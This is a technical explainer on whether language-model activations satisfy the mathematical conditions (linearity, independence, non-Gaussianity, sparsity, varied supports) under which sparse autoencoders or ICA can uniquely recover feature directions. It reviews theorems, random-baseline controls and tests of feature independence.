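# Testing whether language model activations meet the conditions for recovering their features

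## What must be assumed before feature directions can be recovered

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A single entry in this vector seldom has one clear meaning, since the same entry may be high for legal terms, the digit 5 and closing brackets. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, therefore look for directions in activation space, along which many entries change together. One direction might represent the property "is written in French" and another the property "mentions a dog". The hidden variables behind these directions are called features.

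Nobody has a list of a language model's features to check a recovery method against. The most common method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units, each with its own direction. Many of these units look meaningful when people inspect them, but a very different set of directions might have rebuilt the same activations equally well. Statisticians call a problem identifiable when only one answer fits the data. Most of what they know about identifiability comes from work on mixed signals and images that predates language models.

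### The linear feature model

The work starts from one equation:

$$x = Az + \text{noise} = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is an activation with $n$ entries, and $A$ is the dictionary, whose columns $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the feature directions. The feature values for this token are $z_1, \dots, z_m$, most of them zero, and the support is the set of features with non-zero values. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) assumes this form for the activations it studies and aims to learn a dictionary with a close match for every true direction.

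The researcher observes many values of $x$ but neither $A$ nor $z$. Doubling a column of $A$ and halving its feature's value leaves $x$ unchanged, and so does reordering the features along with their columns. These ambiguities are harmless, so identifiability always means uniqueness up to order and scale.

A model can represent more features than its activation space has dimensions if the feature directions need not be exactly perpendicular. A space with $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are almost perpendicular. The overlap between these directions causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference is small when few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives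 the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension and one pushes the number up while the other pushes it down. If they are rarely active together, a positive number almost always means the first feature is active and a negative number the second. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero) recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear readout misses at least half the variance of each.

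The superposition hypothesis is that language models pack features in this way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class it as a hypothesis because neurons with several meanings also appear in networks that have enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Why sparse values give the directions away

If two features have perpendicular directions in a two-dimensional space and there is no noise, the only unknown is the angle by which the pair of directions is rotated.

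Suppose first that both feature values are independent Gaussians (bell curves) with variance 1. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A scatter plot of the activations is a round cloud, and a round cloud looks the same after any rotation. Every angle fits equally well. More data will only make the cloud rounder.

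If the two features are sparse, with each one zero on 90% of tokens independently of the other, then 81% of the points sit at the origin and 18% lie exactly on one of the two feature directions. The remaining 1%, where both features are nonzero, fall elsewhere. The plot is a cross whose arms point along the feature directions, so tilting those directions by 30 degrees tilts the cross by the same amount.

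The two plots can have the same variances and the same (zero) correlation, so a method that uses only those quantities, such as principal component analysis (PCA), cannot tell them apart. They differ in the fourth moment. For a variable $u$ with mean zero, the kurtosis $E[u^4]/E[u^2]^2$ measures how heavy the tails are, and it equals 3 for a Gaussian. The round cloud has a kurtosis of 3 in every direction. If the active values in the sparse example follow a standard Gaussian, the kurtosis is 30 along a feature direction and 16.5 halfway between the two feature directions. Counting non-zero values also distinguishes the feature directions, because the coordinate along a feature direction is non-zero on 10% of tokens, while the coordinate along any mixture of the two is non-zero on 19%.

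Psychologists doing factor analysis met the same ambiguity in the 1930s, and Louis Thurstone proposed resolving it by choosing the rotation with the sparsest factors. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) justifies this choice on the grounds that sparsity implies heavy tails, which Varimax, the standard rotation method, needs to find the right axes. According to *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023), a factor is sparse enough if it is exactly zero more than five-sixths of the time.

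### Recovery from independence

*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) developed the general version of independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for the linear transformation that makes the outputs as independent as possible. Feature values are independent when their joint distribution is the product of their separate distributions, so knowing one value gives no information about the others. PCA only removes correlations, and it forces the directions to be perpendicular.

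The theorem applies when there are as many features as dimensions, $A$ is invertible, and the feature values are independent. The dictionary is then unique if and only if at most one feature is Gaussian. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) describes the assumption of non-Gaussianity as the fundamental difference between ICA and the older multivariate methods.

The proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which states that if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, any variable with non-zero weight in both sums must be Gaussian. Suppose an analyst splits the activations another way into independent outputs, each a weighted sum of the true features. Each non-Gaussian feature must then have non-zero weight in exactly one output. If there are as many outputs as features, each output contains a single feature (the proof needs a short extra step if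 one feature is Gaussian). The argument fails for two Gaussian features, which can be rotated into each other as in the round cloud.

In superposition, there are more features than activation entries ($m > n$). *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) treats this case in full. It builds on an earlier result that if no feature is Gaussian, independence identifies the dictionary if and only if no two columns are collinear (multiples of each other), however many features there are. If a single feature is Gaussian, the number of features is limited. A dictionary in general position is then identifiable with up to $n(n-1)/2$ features, which is 130,816 for an activation with 512 entries.

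Wang and Seigal also give an example in which the arrangement of the directions makes recovery fail. Three features lie in two dimensions along (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and the third is Gaussian. A dictionary with (1,2) in place of (1,1) can then produce exactly the same data, also from independent features. However, the dictionary columns for non-Gaussian features remain unique, even when several other features are Gaussian, so Gaussian noise that is independent of the features need not prevent the recovery of those columns.

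In this setting, independence does not determine the feature values. There are more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many $z$ satisfy $x = Az$ even when $A$ is known, and choosing one requires a further assumption.

For language models, one half of Comon's condition is much easier to meet than the other. Sparse features are non-Gaussian almost by definition. Full independence is hard for properties of text to meet, though some guarantees instead require only a limit on how often two features co-occur. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof et al., 2022) applies the theorem to concept directions in image models, where independence can also fail. In its example, most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds, so "jack-o'-lantern" and "darkness" are dependent and the theorem no longer applies.

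### Recovery from sparsity

A second family of theorems replaces the assumption of independence with the assumption that few features are active at once. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) assume that each activation is a noiseless combination of at most $k$ of the $m$ features. They ask when only one dictionary can rebuild the data using at most $k$ columns per activation.

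One requirement on the directions is that two different codes with at most $k$ active features must never produce the same activation. This is the spark condition. It is equivalent to any $2k$ columns being linearly independent, which is possible only if $n$ is at least $2k$. Separation between pairs is not enough. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. They are as spread out as three directions can be, but they sum to zero, so "all three equally active" and "none active" give the same activation. The same directions meet the requirement if only one feature is ever active at a time. How far apart directions must be therefore depends on how many are in use at once, and quantitative versions of the requirement (low coherence, restricted isometry) make this dependence explicit.

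The other requirement concerns the supports. When $k = 1$, each activation lies on one of $m$ lines through the origin, one per feature. Another dictionary that also uses one column per activation must have a column along each line, and no column can lie along two lines. It is therefore the same dictionary with its columns in another order.

For $k = 2$, the activations lie on planes. Tokens with support {1, 2} span one plane and tokens with support {1, 3} span another, and the two planes intersect in a line along the direction of feature 1. If feature 1 never appeared without feature 2, no second plane would contain feature 1's direction, and any direction in the first plane other than feature 2's could replace it. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) state the exact requirement in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, which is that the supports containing a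 given feature must have only that feature in common.

Hillar and Sommer prove that, under their conditions, any sparsity-constrained method that reconstructs the data has found the true features. Their proof requires $k+1$ samples from every possible support, or about $3 \times 10^{24}$ activations for 1,000 features with 10 active at a time. Garfinkle and Hillar need far fewer distinct supports, as few as $m$, but their bound on the samples per support is still extremely large.

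These sample sizes are sufficient, but far fewer samples are needed when features switch on at random. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) shows that about $n \log n$ samples determine a square dictionary ($m = n$) if each feature switches on independently with the same small probability. The proof uses the same counting argument as the two-dimensional example. A mixture of two features is non-zero wherever either of them is, so it is active on more samples than a single feature, and the features themselves are the sparsest signals that anyone can extract from the data. The result needs fewer samples because it assumes independent switching, which restores part of what the sparse route had avoided assuming.

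Spielman and colleagues also show that the data can determine the features uniquely in cases where an efficient algorithm fails to find them. Uniqueness holds even when a small fixed fraction of all features is active on each sample, but their algorithm provably works only up to roughly $\sqrt{n}$ active features, and methods of its type fail not far above that. A bad result between these two limits is due to the algorithm, since a unique answer exists.

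Real activations are also noisy, and the number of true features, $m$, is unknown. Garfinkle and Hillar's results cover both problems. When the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered directions grows in proportion to it. A dictionary with too many columns may miss some true features, but not all. For example, if there are 100 true features, each in just two supports, a learned dictionary with 110 columns is guaranteed to contain at least 90 of them. The dictionary's size must still be limited, because a dictionary with one column per data point can reconstruct every point with a single active feature and explains nothing. In practice, this concern arises when larger dictionaries split features.

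Neither family of conditions is necessary for recovery, so showing that one condition fails removes only the guarantee that depends on it. Dependent features can still have varied supports, and independent features can be recoverable even when they are too dense for the sparse theorems. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example of a dictionary that violates the spark condition but is still recoverable, because the combinations of features that would cause confusion never occur in the data.

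Everything so far assumes the linear model. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) examines when training would produce activations that fit it, using classifiers whose correct labels depend on hidden variables through some number of linear combinations. If the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are combinations, the part of the activation that affects the output is linear in the hidden variables. If it has fewer, the best possible activations are generally nonlinear. In a test with eight combinations and layers of two to ten dimensions, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one at every width below eight, and both had nearly zero error at widths of eight or more. A layer with enough dimensions can still have superposition, but only because the labels depend on fewer combinations than there are hidden variables. If the hidden variables are also sparse and the combinations satisfy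 the spark condition, sparse dictionary learning can recover each variable.

### Agreement between fits and agreement with the truth

The theorems compare a fitted dictionary with a true one, but in a language model the true one can't be observed. Researchers can instead fit a dictionary twice and compare the results. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives the two comparisons separate names. A method has statistical identifiability if all its optimal fits to the same data agree, up to a simple transformation such as reordering and within some tolerance. It has structural identifiability if the fit matches the hidden variables that generated the data.

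A method can return the same directions on every run and still not recover the true feature directions. For example, if the data come from two features whose directions are 60 degrees apart, PCA returns the same two perpendicular directions on every run, provided the principal variances differ. At least one of them must be wrong, because the true directions are not perpendicular.

If two fits differ by more than the order and scale of their features, they cannot both be the true dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore treats agreement between SAE training runs as a prerequisite for finding any ground truth. Agreement also has the advantage of being measurable on real activations.

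The definitions concern perfect optimisation on unlimited data, whereas real training stops at whatever solution it reaches. If two runs disagree, the procedure is unreliable, but the activations may still have a unique sparse decomposition that better training would find. Nelson and colleagues give an example of an ambiguity that a better procedure mostly resolves. For a broad class of networks, separately trained copies agree only up to a rotation and a small error, and applying ICA afterwards removes most of the rotation.

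### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

An SAE approaches the sparse-coding problem with two layers of weights. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the encoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as a ReLU. The decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$. Each entry of $f(x)$ is the value of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. The columns together form the learned dictionary. Keeping the word "latent" for what the SAE learns and "feature" for what the model contains leaves open whether the two match.

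Training adjusts the weights to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while few latents are active. The number of active latents is the L0, and it is awkward to minimise directly, since nudging a latent's value almost never changes the count and so gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. Cunningham and colleagues used the classical substitute, a penalty on the sum of the latent values (the L1 norm):

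$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. The dictionary directions also had fixed lengths, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking all latent values and lengthening the directions to match, without making the codes sparser.

The L1 penalty makes latent values too low, an effect Barez and colleagues call shrinkage. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature with value $a$ along a latent's unit-length direction. The latent value $f$ that minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is $f = a - \lambda/2$. Every feature stronger than $\lambda/2$ is therefore underestimated by $\lambda/2$, and any weaker feature gets a latent value of zero.

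Two later designs avoid this by deciding which latents are active without pushing down the values of those that are. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the L0 in advance. Barez and colleagues found that published values of $k$ commonly run from 32 to 150. Every token gets the same number of active latents, however many features it contains. BatchTopK instead fixes the average at $k$ latents per token across a batch, so some tokens can use more than others. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold, and encoder outputs below it are set to zero while those above it are unchanged. Like the L0, the threshold provides no slope for training to follow, so training uses an approximate gradient. A reported L0 therefore depends on the method's settings at least as much as on the language model, and in a TopK SAE it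 depends only on $k$.

SAEs differ considerably from what the theorems assume. The sparse-coding results assume that the codes are correct, however hard they are to compute, while an SAE must compute them with one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity. Most SAEs allow only positive latent values, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* notes, so a feature that takes both signs needs two latents. SAEs also never reconstruct activations exactly. Shi and colleagues report that one SAE variant has a recovery guarantee under a specified model of the activations, but that for the standard training objective, some exact solutions recover the true features only under stringent sparsity. They stress that good reconstruction alone is not enough to distinguish one set of hidden directions from another.

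When an SAE recovers feature directions poorly, the cause may be the activations or the SAE itself. The table lists the conditions the activations must meet, and the limit on dictionary size that the researcher has to supply.

| Condition | Which theorems use it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity: $x$ is a weighted sum of fixed directions plus noise | Both families | Activations that distort or combine features nonlinearly |
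| Independence: no feature value carries information about another | ICA; in part, the results for random sparse codes | Features that predict each other, such as darkness and jack-o'-lanterns |
| Non-Gaussian values: at most one Gaussian feature | ICA | Several bell-shaped features, free to rotate among themselves |
| Sparsity: at most $k$ features active, with $2k \le n$ | Sparse coding | Tokens with too many features active at once |
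| Varied supports: the supports containing a feature share only that feature | Sparse coding | A feature that never appears without a particular companion |
| Separated directions: no two collinear (ICA), or any $2k$ linearly independent (sparse coding) | Both families | Duplicate directions, and groups of directions that cancel |
| Limited dictionary size: few more columns than true features | Sparse coding | Dictionaries large enough to memorise the data |

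## How an assumption about hidden features can be tested

The conditions in the table concern the true features and their directions, but a researcher studying a language model has only its activations and, after training an SAE, a set of latents. Nelson and colleagues point out the same problem with a theorem about contrastive learning, another way of training networks. The theorem requires the hidden variables to vary in a particular way, which nobody can check without already knowing those variables.

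Some consequences of the conditions can be checked in the activations. For example, independent sparse features produce heavy tails along the feature directions, but heavy tails can also arise without any features. If a random half of the points in a round Gaussian cloud are moved to three times their distance from the origin, the kurtosis rises from 3 to 4.92 in every direction. The cloud is still round, so no direction is special. A prediction is therefore a useful test only if it would be false for activations without the hypothesised structure.

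### Why sparse latents prove little

Most tests treat an SAE's latents as stand-ins for the features, which makes the argument circular. For example, the researcher sets the L0 of a TopK SAE, so a low L0 is not evidence that activations contain few features.

An encoder can produce sparse codes without training. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced the encoder of a 131,072-latent SAE with a random one and adjusted a single threshold until the two had about the same average L0 (122.6 and 127.8).

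*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) traces the circularity to the encoder's design. An encoder computes a weighted sum for each latent, then replaces the resulting list with the nearest one its design allows. A ReLU encoder allows any list without negative numbers, while a TopK encoder also limits the number of non-zero entries to $k$. These rules restrict where in activation space a latent can be active. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. Whether a TopK latent is active also depends on the values of the other latents, so its boundary can be more complicated, but the fixed $k$ suits only concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions. In experiments on synthetic data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that did not fit their assumptions,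 so a concept's absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the language model lacks it.

Measuring latents instead of features can also reverse the result. Suppose a model has one feature for animals and another for dogs, so the dog feature is never active without the animal feature. An SAE might learn one latent for dogs and another for all other animals. These latents never co-occur, so a researcher who measured them would wrongly conclude that the features never co-occur either.

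One way to test whether data has sparse features is to measure something the training set-up doesn't fix, such as how well an SAE reconstructs its input at a given sparsity. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, comparing toy data built from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation. At equal reconstruction quality, the SAE's codes for the toy data were much sparser, so the comparison detected the sparse structure. But most of the difference disappeared when they first passed both datasets through a small untrained network. Apparently, an untrained network can transform even noise so that an SAE can encode it fairly sparsely.

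### Four possible causes of failed recovery

An identifiability theorem implies that an SAE will find the true features only with several further premises:

1. The activations meet the theorem's conditions.
2. The training objective is lowest at the true features.
3. The optimiser reaches that lowest point.
4. The encoder can compute the correct codes.

If recovery fails, at least one premise is false, but the failure alone doesn't show which. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes the same problem for a researcher who searches an SAE for a grammatical distinction and finds nothing. The cause may be the choice of activations, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data or the encoder.

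The training objective can favour the wrong features even when the optimiser works perfectly. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions are usually active together, each with value 1. Representing them with two separate latents gives an L1 penalty proportional to 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with a penalty proportional to 1.41. An SAE may therefore reach a lower loss by learning the mixture, even if the features also occur separately often enough for the data to determine them uniquely.

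Researchers can separate the causes more easily when they have planted the features themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built noiseless activations with 100 entries from 3,200 random directions. Each feature switched on independently, with 20 active on average. The features were non-Gaussian and no two directions were collinear, so the ICA theorem guarantees a unique dictionary. The SAEs had the correct dictionary size and L0. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200. The BatchTopK count includes a feature if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

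Optimisation is the most likely cause of the BatchTopK SAE's failure. The TopK SAE succeeded with the same data and the same kind of one-layer encoder, so neither of those explains it. The objective does not explain it either, because the true dictionary with the correct codes would have explained all the variance at the permitted L0, whereas the BatchTopK SAE explained about 67%. Recovery was worse when some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in text. In that case, the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and three other designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

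*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that when features outnumber dimensions, no encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity can recover every sparse code. Algorithms that refine the code over many steps can come close. The encoder's resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap closes only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough, so a poor code may also be due to poor optimisation.

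*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the encoder matters by keeping the dictionaries of trained SAEs and replacing their encoders with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for a sparse code separately for each activation. FISTA recovered the planted feature values almost perfectly when it was given the true dictionary, with average correlations of at least 0.95 for up to 10,000 features. With an SAE's dictionary, it did little better than the SAE's own encoder. The SAE's directions were therefore wrong, and a better method of finding codes could not correct them. The encoder may still have contributed to these errors, because the SAE learned its directions while relying on the encoder's codes.

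Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used FISTA to learn a dictionary from scratch. With 100 features, its average correlation rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the number of samples grew to 1,000, while the SAEs still failed with more data. With 10,000 features, the FISTA method also fell, to about 0.3, so failure at that scale is not limited to SAEs.

Small choices in training an SAE can matter just as much. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) on artificial languages, then replaced the activations with SAE reconstructions and counted how many generated strings were still valid. With the same transformer, trained on a language of arithmetic expressions, 99.88% of strings were valid when the TopK SAEs used no normalisation, and 0% were valid when the SAEs' inputs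 and reconstructions were normalised.

Nobody can score recovery directly on real activations, but researchers can compare different methods on the same activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did this on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, with eight text-classification datasets. Classifiers averaged 95.79% accuracy on the FISTA method's codes, 94.63% on a TopK SAE's codes and 95.62% on the raw activations. At least part of the SAE's shortfall therefore comes from the method. However, accurate classification does not require the true features, so the FISTA result does not prove recovery.

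### What a broken condition implies

Even if a test shows convincingly that the activations break a condition, the features may still be recoverable, because most of the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a dictionary may violate the spark condition only for combinations of features that never occur.

The same caution applies to the proof about encoders, which concerns every possible sparse code. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* contrasts it with earlier theorems that a one-layer encoder succeeds on typical data if its weights start close enough to the true dictionary.

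A few conditions are necessary for recovering features. If two features have the same direction, the activation depends only on the sum of their contributions, so no method that uses activations alone can separate them. No such method can separate two independent Gaussian features in the square case ($m = n$) either. Finding either situation would show that the features concerned cannot be recovered from activations alone, whereas finding that two features are correlated would not.

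### Controls with random directions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs null controls, in which researchers run the same analysis on a system that lacks the structure they are looking for. In 2009, for example, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The choice of control matters, because randomising all of a network's weights tests something different from randomising one block or using a partly trained copy.

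Korznikov and colleagues applied the idea to SAE dictionaries. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, along with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents keep random directions, and only the encoder and biases learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction starts at random and can turn, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
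- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder keeps random weights, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They compared the versions on four kinds of metric. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. Sparse probing selects the one or five latents that best indicate a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and trains a classifier on them. With a single latent, random guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing copies latent values from one input to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs.

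| Activations | Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 12 | Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Gemma, layer 19 | Fully trained | 0.887 | 0.806 | 0.900 | 0.512 |
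| | Frozen decoder | 0.555 | 0.730 | 0.818 | 0.493 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.812 | 0.758 | 0.823 | 0.509 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.812 | 0.492 |
| Llama, layer 16 | Fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.874 | 0.533 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.771 | 0.491 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.848 | 0.519 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.492 |

The fourth metric was automated interpretability. One language model described a latent from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. On layer 12 of Gemma, average accuracy was 0.90 for fully trained latents and 0.88 for soft-frozen ones. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

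Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match trained SAEs and that these metrics cannot certify meaningful features. The metrics are weak evidence, because a dictionary for Gemma has 73,728 latents and some of them will track a given concept by chance. But "match" overstates the results. On layer 12, the frozen decoder nearly ties with trained SAEs on single-latent probing and the soft-frozen decoder nearly ties with them on causal editing, but neither comes close on every metric. Across all the models and designs, trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The non-significant differences are not evidence of equality, because each version had only three runs.

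Some of the ties on causal editing may tell us little about the SAEs. One frozen JumpReLU SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for its trained counterpart. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. Most of the scores for Gemma's layer 19 and for Llama are close to 0.5, which suggests that editing barely worked there with any SAE.

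### Controls with random language models

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead and trained the SAE normally. They compared trained models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with copies that had random weights. In many settings, the SAEs had similar reconstruction and automated interpretability scores on both, especially for the larger models. In another control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token fresh Gaussian noise in place of its usual input vector. Interpretability scores then fell close to chance. The scores therefore seem to depend on each token having a consistent vector, which a random model also provides.

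Latents in random and trained models differed in a way that average interpretability scores did not show. In random models, latents at every depth were mostly active on one or a few specific tokens. For example, one was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". In trained models, later layers had more latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

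The single-token latents may be correct. Before the first layer of a random model, every activation is one of a fixed set of token vectors, so exactly one feature is active at a time and the sparse-coding conditions hold easily. Heap and colleagues also show that multiplying activations by a random matrix $W$ turns $x = Dz$ into $Wx = (WD)z$, which has a new dictionary but the same sparse feature values. A random model is a good control for the claim that training created the features. It is a poor control for the claim that the activations contain recoverable features, because a random model's activations can contain them too.

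Comparing trained directions with random ones tests a different claim. If the random directions score as well, the score is no evidence that the SAE learned the right directions. But the true features could still exist, and the SAE could have found them.

### The case for trained SAEs

The frozen versions were not entirely random, and soft-frozen latents had ample room to learn. A latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn until its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, single-latent probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, so this freedom does not fully explain the results. But the encoder could still learn freely, and both probing and automated interpretability depend on when latents are active, not on their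 decoder directions.

The metrics may also be too noisy to detect a modest advantage of trained SAEs over random directions. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeatedly evaluated a single SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Scores from two single evaluations had to differ by at least 0.035 on single-latent probing, or 0.016 on automated interpretability, for the difference to be reliable. When Chanin compared four similar SAE designs, each trained with three seeds, a different design scored highest on single-latent probing with each seed.

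Other tests do separate trained from random dictionaries. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on the circuit that a language model uses to identify who receives something in a sentence. A few latents from a dictionary with a frozen decoder controlled this circuit markedly less well than a few from trained dictionaries. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAEs to examine predictions about clinical trials, found that names predicted the activity of trained latents better than that of random directions. On matching entries between biomedical vocabularies, *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* reports a lead of 0.10–0.13 over a random dictionary in mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the correct match always comes first. However, 11% of the random dictionary's units were never active in the sample used to set its threshold, which put it at a disadvantage.

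These results are good evidence that SAEs learn something real about activations, but not that their latents are the true features. PCA directions would also reconstruct activations better than random ones, but PCA directions are always perpendicular, so they cannot match the true directions where those are not.

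## Are features statistically independent?

Comon's theorem requires feature values to be independent. Other recovery results place a condition on the supports (which features are active on each input), requiring features to switch on independently or at least to coincide rarely. Independent values imply independent supports, but the converse is false, because two features could switch on independently and still both be stronger than usual whenever they coincide.

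A feature's value can also depend on its values at earlier tokens. If one token is in French, the next one almost certainly is too. "Written in French" can have this dependence and still be independent of "mentions a dog" at each token.

### Values after independent component analysis

Ordinary correlation cannot test whether ICA has found independent components, because ICA produces uncorrelated components from any data. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, use the next simplest statistic, the higher-order correlation

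$$E(S_i^2 S_j^2),$$

where $S_i$ and $S_j$ are two components with mean zero and variance 1. If they are independent, the expectation splits into $E(S_i^2)\,E(S_j^2) = 1$. A value other than 1 therefore proves dependence. A value of 1 does not prove independence, since some kinds of dependence leave this average unchanged.

For sparse components, the statistic is roughly how often two components are non-zero together, divided by how often that would happen by chance. Suppose each is non-zero on 10% of tokens, always with the same strength and a random sign. By chance, they would be non-zero together on 1% of tokens, so the statistic equals 2 if this happens on 2% of tokens and 0 if it never happens.

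Oyama and colleagues applied ICA to 300-dimensional word vectors from skip-gram with negative sampling, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Components with related meanings were dependent. The component with top words "dishes" and "sauce" scored 1.93 with the one for "beer" and "ale", and the component for "blood" and "organs" scored 2.12 with the one for "disorder" and "mental". The food component scored 0.99 with a component led by "statesman" and "astronomer". These examples are extremes, because the researchers chose the high-scoring pairs from the 50 most dependent of 44,850 possible pairs and chose each low-scoring partner because its score was closest to 1.

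They also tested more systematically whether dependent components are closer in meaning. For each of 100 components, GPT-4o mini judged whether the component's top words were closer in meaning to those of its most dependent partner or to those of a random partner from the least dependent 30%. It chose the dependent partner in 69% of comparisons and the random one in 27%. When they used the fifth most dependent partner instead, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%.

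Much of the dependence comes from words that belong to both components. For example, "ribose" and "deoxyribose" have large values on both the "dna" and "acid" components, which score 2.32 as a pair.

The underlying features could be independent even though the ICA components are dependent, because ICA can return at most 300 components here. If the word vectors contain more than 300 features, some features must contribute to several components, and by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem those components are then dependent even if all the features are independent. This dependence can be large. If a feature with a kurtosis of 30, like the sparse ones in the two-dimensional example, supplies a fifth of the variance of each of two components, it adds 0.2 × 0.2 × 27 = 1.08 to their higher-order correlation, where 27 is its excess over the Gaussian value of 3. A separate biochemistry feature could therefore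 explain most of the link between "dna" and "acid". The results rule out 300 independent features in 300 dimensions, but not a larger number of independent features in superposition.

A shared scale can also raise the statistic. The round Gaussian cloud with half its points moved outwards has no special directions, yet any two perpendicular directions in it score 1.64. A shared scale can't be the main explanation for the word vectors' scores, because it would raise the score of every pair, and some pairs stayed at 1.

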